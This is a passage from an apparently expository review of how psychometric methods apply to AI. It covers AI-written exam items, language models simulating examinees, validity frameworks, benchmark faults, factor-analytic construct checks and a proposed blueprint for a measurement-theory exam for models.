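*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes ten-item multiple-choice exams that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for American college courses. The model drafted a question from the course materials, then judged it good or bad in response to a second prompt. The prompt for the next question included examples of both kinds. Once the model had 20 good questions, they went through another round of judging, which removed any with a disputed answer and kept the ten that seemed hardest.

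Students in 71 classes took these exams. For comparison, students in 20 statistics classes answered questions written by experts for an Advanced Placement (AP) practice exam, which American high-school students use to prepare for college credit.

| | AI-written exams | AP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,208 | 478 |
| Right answers | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination | 1.3 | 1.2 |
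| Reliability where the exam is most precise | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Difficulty is measured in standard deviations of student ability, so the AI-written questions suited students of slightly below-average ability. The small difference in discrimination could easily be due to chance. On these figures, the model wrote items about as good as the experts'.

Caution is warranted because Isley and colleagues didn't assign the exams at random, and the AP questions went only to statistics classes. The model was also given five questions from the same AP exam as examples.

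A less obvious problem is that very few students answered each AI-written item, because the 71 classes had about 17 students each and most courses had their own exam. Each AP question had about 200 answers on average. The statistical model deals with sparse data by pulling uncertain estimates towards the overall average. That makes the averages in the table fairly trustworthy, but it could hide bad items. Isley and colleagues report that none of the AI-written items had low discrimination, compared with 8% of the AP questions, but we might see this even if some of the AI-written items were poor.

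High discrimination also doesn't show that an item tests what it is meant to test. The ability scale in this study combined the final exam with an earlier test of general quantitative reasoning. A chemistry item that mostly required general reasoning could therefore discriminate very well.

A smaller study, *ChatGPT vs. DeepSeek* (2025), compared test items that the two tools wrote for an undergraduate course in educational measurement. Each tool wrote ten items, one for each learning outcome. Experts reviewed the items and the researchers revised them before 120 students took the test. The two sets didn't differ significantly in difficulty or discrimination, and only three of the 20 items discriminated poorly.

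But these results describe the items after human revision, and the study had no human-written items for comparison. The revisions may be more informative. The experts found that the questions and correct answers were generally sound, and most of the changes were to the wrong options. Good wrong options are hard to write, even for someone who knows the subject perfectly, because they have to match mistakes that students really make, as those in Kelly's item do.

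### Standing in for examinees

Test makers usually try out an item on hundreds or thousands of people before it counts towards anyone's score. In *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees*, Maeda (2024) tried to replace those people with language models. A high exam score doesn't help here, because a model that answers everything correctly can't stand in for pupils, who make mistakes. Säuberli and colleagues also found that models' wrong answers seldom resemble people's.

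Maeda therefore trained models to make pupils' mistakes. He produced 61 versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, with one for each ability level from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1. He trained each version on 396 English grammar items to predict how likely pupils of that ability were to choose each option. Maeda then tested the versions on 70 new items for which he already had pupils' results.

The correlation between the predicted and true chances of a right answer was 0.82. This figure makes the predictions look better than they are, because the examinees ranged from very weak to very strong and the training had built in the assumption that stronger examinees do better. A test maker mainly wants to know how the items differ. The correlation was 0.49 for the share of pupils who get an item right and 0.50 for discrimination.

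For difficulty it was only 0.08. In the IRT model Maeda used, an item's difficulty is

$$b = -\frac{d}{1.7\,a}$$

where $a$ is its discrimination and $d$ sets the chance that a person of average ability gets it right. On 11 of the 70 items, the strong and weak versions did about equally well, so the estimate of $a$ was close to zero or negative. Dividing by a number near zero gives wild results. If $d$ is 0.5, an item with $a = 0.5$ has a difficulty of −0.6, but one with $a = 0.02$ has a difficulty of −14.7. Without the 11 items, the correlation for difficulty rises to 0.59.

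Maeda could identify the failures because he had the pupils' results. With a new item, a test maker couldn't tell whether the item was bad or the simulation had failed, and would still need to try the item on pupils.

Later work also suggests that training matters more than general ability. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to answer at a stated level of ability and reports good results, particularly for discrimination. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) asked 42 models to estimate the discrimination of reading items without such training and found the estimates unreliable. Any of the leading models could probably define discrimination, so knowing the concept isn't enough to estimate it reliably.

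*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out that a model simulating questionnaire answers may also reproduce the average answer to every item and still get the relationships between items wrong. Reliability and factor analysis depend on those relationships. The usual check compares the factor loadings from simulated and real answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On a questionnaire with 17 items and three factors, random solutions could score above 0.85, so a high score may be little evidence of agreement.

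Baldwin (2025), in *Using Generative AI to Develop a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*, used models for a narrower task, putting two versions of a medical licensing exam on one scale. This normally requires the versions to share items or test takers, but Baldwin instead used item properties estimated by a language model. The method was accurate when the two versions were about equally difficult, but a common scale matters most when their difficulty differs.

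### Is this the same pattern as in the quiz?

In the quiz, both models got the calculations right but, by the printed key, got the conceptual question wrong. Koçak's conclusions sound similar, but Koçak tested only the calculations. The simulation programs match the quiz results better, since the models wrote tidy code but chose the wrong method. However, item response trees are a much rarer topic than factor analysis, so the models may have had less material to learn from.

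Item writing is an exception to the pattern. Deciding what to ask and which wrong answers will tempt students takes a lot of judgement, but o3-mini did it about as well as experts. Perhaps it helps that good exam questions are extremely common in models' training text, unlike data on how pupils answered them.

These studies don't provide criterion evidence for the exam, because their models don't appear to have taken a measurement exam as well. Koçak used only one model, as did Isley and colleagues, so neither study could have calculated a correlation between exam score and quality of work anyway. With four models, as in the simulation study, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. If all the models got full marks on the exam, their scores wouldn't vary, so no correlation could be calculated.

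### A comparison from medicine

Medical researchers have compared exam results and practical results for the same models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK read invented medical scenarios and had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

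The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than the control group. The models alone were right about what to do in 56% of cases, while their users were right in at most 44%, about the same as the control group.

Information got lost at two points in the conversations. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of them, well below 95%, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many people then left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The models offered 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of them correct, and users were not very good at picking the right ones.

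Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. With only three models and about two dozen questions per scenario, some of this mismatch could be noise, and we can't tell from the study whether a much stronger model would have helped people more. The researchers collected the data in 2024, and all three models are now old.

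The outcome also depends on who the user is. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a benefit for doctors, but also a new kind of error. Psychometricians are more like the doctors than like the public. Also, an agent that reads the data file doesn't depend on the user to describe it.

But a data file doesn't contain everything that matters. Suppose a school asks a model how reliable its essay marks are and uploads the marks from a trial in which three teachers marked every essay. If nobody mentions that only one teacher will mark each essay in the real exam, the model may reasonably report the version of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in harshness between teachers. Even a model that could pass any exam on the subject could give the school the wrong number if it didn't ask how the marks would be used.

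## How would a valid measurement-theory exam for models be built?

Before the school with the essay marks could use a model's exam score, someone would have to argue from the model's answers to the school's decision. Michael Kane's approach to validation divides such an argument into four inferences. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain them for tests of doctors and other health workers:

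| Inference | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark captures what the test taker did | checks of the wording, options and answer key; training for markers |
| Generalization | The score reflects performance on everything the exam could have asked | a plan for sampling topics; enough items; reliability estimates |
| Extrapolation | Exam performance reflects performance in real work | realistic tasks; correlations with measures of the work; comparisons of experts with novices |
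| Decision | The performance is a good reason for acting | the benefits and harms of acting on the score |

One answer key in the three-item quiz depends on a single textbook's vocabulary. Three items on reliability also can't represent a course, and nobody compared the models' answers with any psychometric work the models had done.

The last inference can fail even when the others hold. Cook and Hatala's example is the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it often gives high readings in healthy men, which leads to needless biopsies, and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help.

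*Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains that generalization extends only to the tasks an exam might reasonably have included, given its syllabus. We could use a model's score on a long first-year exam to estimate how it would do on other first-year questions. Predicting whether the model would spot a bad reliability estimate in a client's report requires extrapolation.

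Cook and Hatala advise test makers to start with the assumptions they doubt most. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks for little more than accuracy and consistency when researchers use a model to classify texts. Claims that a model has some psychological property need far more evidence, and comparing models' average scores with people's also requires measurement invariance.

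### A teaching exam that starts from the job

Test designers who use evidence-centred design, a method from educational testing, start with what they want to be able to say about the test taker, whereas many benchmark makers start with existing questions. The designers then decide what behavior would be evidence for that claim and write tasks that call for that behavior. Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) used this method in *A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark* to build a Russian-language exam on teaching, intended only for language models.

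The method has three parts: the proficiency, task and evidence models. For the proficiency model, the team went through Russia's professional standard for teachers and picked out duties that a teacher might hand to an assistant, such as preparing assignments and reviewing pupils' work. For the task model, experts divided the field into 16 content areas, from classroom management to teaching mathematics, and set three levels of difficulty: reproducing a fact, understanding a situation, and applying knowledge to a problem. A blueprint, the plan for an exam's contents, linked the areas and levels to the duties. The evidence model defines which responses count and how to score them. In this exam, the language model had to choose exactly the right options from a list of four or more, with no partial credit.

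After some training, 34 specialists wrote the items. Their instructions were to base wrong options on errors they had seen in their own work and to avoid popular sources. One item asks how a teacher should speak to first-graders from migrant families who know little Russian. The correct answer is to talk to them constantly, describing what is happening in simple words.

Each item then went through three rounds of review. Subject leaders checked its answer key and its place in the blueprint, test specialists checked its form, and the project's managers looked for problems specific to language models, such as clues that only a machine could use. The process produced 3,936 new items.

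GPT-4 got 39.2% of the questions right, and Kardanova and colleagues concluded that it knew too little for teachers to rely on it. They also report scores of 43.9% for reproduction, 48.2% for understanding and 41% for application, but the four figures can't all be right, because an overall score can't be lower than the score at every level. Averaging their results for the 16 areas gives about 40%, 41% and 35% for the three levels, so application was probably the hardest, though not by much.

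This exam has much better evidence for scoring and generalization than the measurement quiz does. The 39% is still hard to interpret because the team deliberately left out very simple questions, required GPT-4 to reply with letters alone, and didn't give the exam to any people. With only one test taker, the team also couldn't do item analysis, so an item that GPT-4 missed may be hard or may have a wrong key. Extrapolation is the weakest inference, because the duties the team started from include reviewing pupils' work, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't require.

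### Common faults in benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts chose the 445 benchmarks in the review. For each, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from the results. A second reviewer reduced these notes to a fixed set of answers.

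The commonest faults were these:

- About 22% of the papers didn't define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the others were contested.
- About 39% took at least some of their items from whatever material was easy to get.
- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- About 47% gave no evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

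These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a version of kappa that treats every answer as equally likely by chance. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.52 would mean they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. A benchmark can also be sound even if its makers never discuss validity.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the construct, measure only that, sample items representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyze errors, and justify the claim to validity. Some of the detailed advice is easy to follow, such as letting a model try again if it failed only because of the answer format. Of the eight recommendations, the measurement quiz best follows the one on error analysis, because Zhong and colleagues printed and discussed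 every answer.

### Checking constructs with thousands of models

A good written justification doesn't show that a test behaves as its makers expect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looks for evidence of that in the scores of many models. If two benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. The two sets of scores should also correlate more with each other than with scores on a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity.

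One difficulty is that larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so two unrelated tests may correlate just because both reflect size. Kearns therefore puts size into the statistical model:

$$\xi_j = w_j \log n + u_j \qquad\qquad x_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,\xi_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters in a language model, $\xi_j$ is one of its capabilities, $w_j$ is how much that capability grows with size, and $u_j$ is the part that size doesn't explain. The score on test $i$ is $x_i$, the loading $\lambda_{ij}$ is how strongly it depends on capability $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. Before fitting this, Kearns transforms the share of right answers $B$, using the success rate $c$ expected from guessing. Apart from two constants, the transformation is

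$$x = \log\frac{B - c}{1 - B}$$

On a four-option test, 62.5% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and it becomes 0.

The data are the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with tasks such as counting objects, following logical arguments and detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns considers this factor a stand-in for model size. The new statistical model found three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on common-sense judgement, and the third on long chains of reasoning.

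However, the transformation, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted the transformed scores without size and got almost the same factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%.

Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predict scores on a set of puzzles left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. About 70% of the total improvement came from a single set of puzzles. Kearns's method is a promising way to examine a collection of benchmarks, but it is too early to treat the three factors as established abilities.

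The measurement quiz can't be analyzed this way. By the printed key, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 got the same two items right, so their results don't vary. Three items would be too few even with thousands of language models, because a one-factor model estimates three loadings from three correlations and can nearly always match them exactly, whether or not the items measure the same thing. Companies also seldom publish the size of their leading models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks, which suggests how much material this kind of check needs.

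### A blueprint for measurement theory

Suppose some instructors want to build a better exam. They first have to settle the claim it should support, for example that a model knows first-year measurement theory well enough to draft reliability analyses for a psychometrician to check. A 200-item blueprint, based on the chapters of Bandalos's textbook and the *Selected topics* exam list, might look like this:

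| Topic | Weight | Calculation items | Judgement items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized scores and norms | 10% | 12 | 8 |
| Writing items and questionnaires | 10% | 0 | 20 |
| Item analysis | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Reliability and the SEM | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement and consistency of raters | 10% | 8 | 12 |
| Validity | 15% | 4 | 26 |
| Factor analysis | 10% | 8 | 12 |
| IRT and adaptive testing | 10% | 14 | 6 |
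| Item bias and invariance | 5% | 4 | 6 |

This would correct the quiz's narrow coverage, and 200 items would reduce the margin of error to between 4 and 7 points for most scores. A topic with 20 items would still have a margin of about 18 points at a score of 80%, so results by topic would be rough.

The weights are only a proposal, and a panel of instructors from several universities should set the final ones. A model that gets every calculation item and 70% of the judgement items right would score 82% on this exam, but 88% if the numbers of calculation and judgement items were swapped. Because the total depends on the weights, the two kinds of item should have separate scores.

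An item that tests judgement shouldn't name the formula. Suppose a report gives a test's reliability as 0.92 for pupils in grades 3 to 8 together, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. It recommends the test for ranking pupils within grade 5, where the standard deviation is 5. The test taker must decide whether the figure supports the recommendation. It doesn't, because the error variance is 100 × 0.08 = 8, and if that also holds in grade 5, the reliability there is only 1 − 8/25 = 0.68. Some versions should contain a sound recommendation so that a model can't succeed by always objecting. For example, the standard deviation in grade 5 could be 9.5. Items like this take longer to write, and the free-text answers need a marker.

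Each item should have parallel versions, with different numbers, settings or directions of reasoning, so that memorized answers help less. Lin cites a test of reasoning about false beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. Three versions of the exam would require 600 items, or the work of about five writers at the rate of Kardanova's team. The instructors would also have to try the versions on students to check that they are equally difficult.

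To limit contamination, the instructors should write new items and keep them unpublished. The exercises in Bandalos's textbook cover both calculation and concepts, but the book comes with the answers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the items. They can check the quiz's rater item only because Zhong and colleagues printed it. A reasonable compromise is to let outside experts inspect the items in confidence, and to publish one version with its key after each round of testing. Even then, running the exam on a company's servers shows the company the questions, so the instructors would need the company to agree not to keep them.

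The writers should state the convention that each answer key uses. The rater item could begin with the textbook's definitions of reliability and agreement. This removes the ambiguity but gives away a distinction the item was meant to test, so a separate item should test it. Two experts from other universities should answer every item before seeing the key, and the writers should revise any item on which the experts disagree. Without this review, about 13 of the 200 items would be faulty at the error rate that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU.

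Repeated runs are cheap but add little precision. If $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between items in the model's chance of success, $V_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs on the same item, $n$ is the number of items and $r$ the number of runs, the standard error of the total score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{run}}/r}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% and the largest variation between runs that Lelièvre and colleagues found, one run of 200 items has a standard error of 2.8 points. Five runs reduce it only to 2.7, while doubling the number of items would reduce it to 2.0. Repeated runs are still useful because they show which answers are stable.

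Scores from a student comparison group would replace the teachers' impression that o1-preview was at or beyond first-year level. Students who have just finished the course would answer the same items under the same conditions as the models. If 120 students each answered 50 of the 200 items, the instructors could estimate the students' average well, but each item would have only 30 answers, far too few to test invariance item by item. Recruiting hundreds more students would be hard in such a small field, though education and psychology students also take these courses.

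Finally, a practical task would provide evidence for extrapolation. The model gets software, a data file and a short request from a client, and writes a report. Some files should contain faulty data, and some requests should be incomplete, as the school's was. Two psychometricians would mark each report without knowing whether a student or a model wrote it. With ten cases, five runs of each and 20 minutes per marker for each report, marking takes 33 hours of expert time for each model. To find out whether the written exam predicts performance on this task, the instructors would need scores on both for many models.

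### When models get everything right

An exam like this could soon be useless, since leading models probably get nearly all the calculation items right already. Benchmarks go out of date quickly. The public leaderboard that Kearns used stopped taking submissions in March 2025, because its creators thought its tests no longer covered what newer models could do.

An exam that every model passes can still show that each one answers questions on the material reliably, though it can't rank them. If a model answers all 200 questions correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of similar questions it would get right is about 98% to 100%. The instructors could stop there and treat the written exam as a minimum requirement.

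The exam's builders could also keep replacing items. A program can generate any number of calculation items with their answers, but good judgement items are harder to generate. Kardanova and colleagues suggest using IRT to keep the results on one scale, but items that every model gets right don't help link an old set to a new one. Students' answers could still provide the link, but only if the items' relative difficulty is similar for students and models.

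Kardanova and colleagues warn that if test makers make the exam harder by choosing items because models fail them, the exam stops reflecting what matters in the job. An exam full of obscure questions about estimating IRT models might separate the best language models for another year, but it would be weak evidence of whether they can analyze a school's essay marks.

The practical task probably has more room for improvement, because real requests can go wrong in many ways. A school that only wants to know whether to trust a model's reliability figures might do better to spend its whole budget on practical cases, even though they cost much more per model than the written exam.
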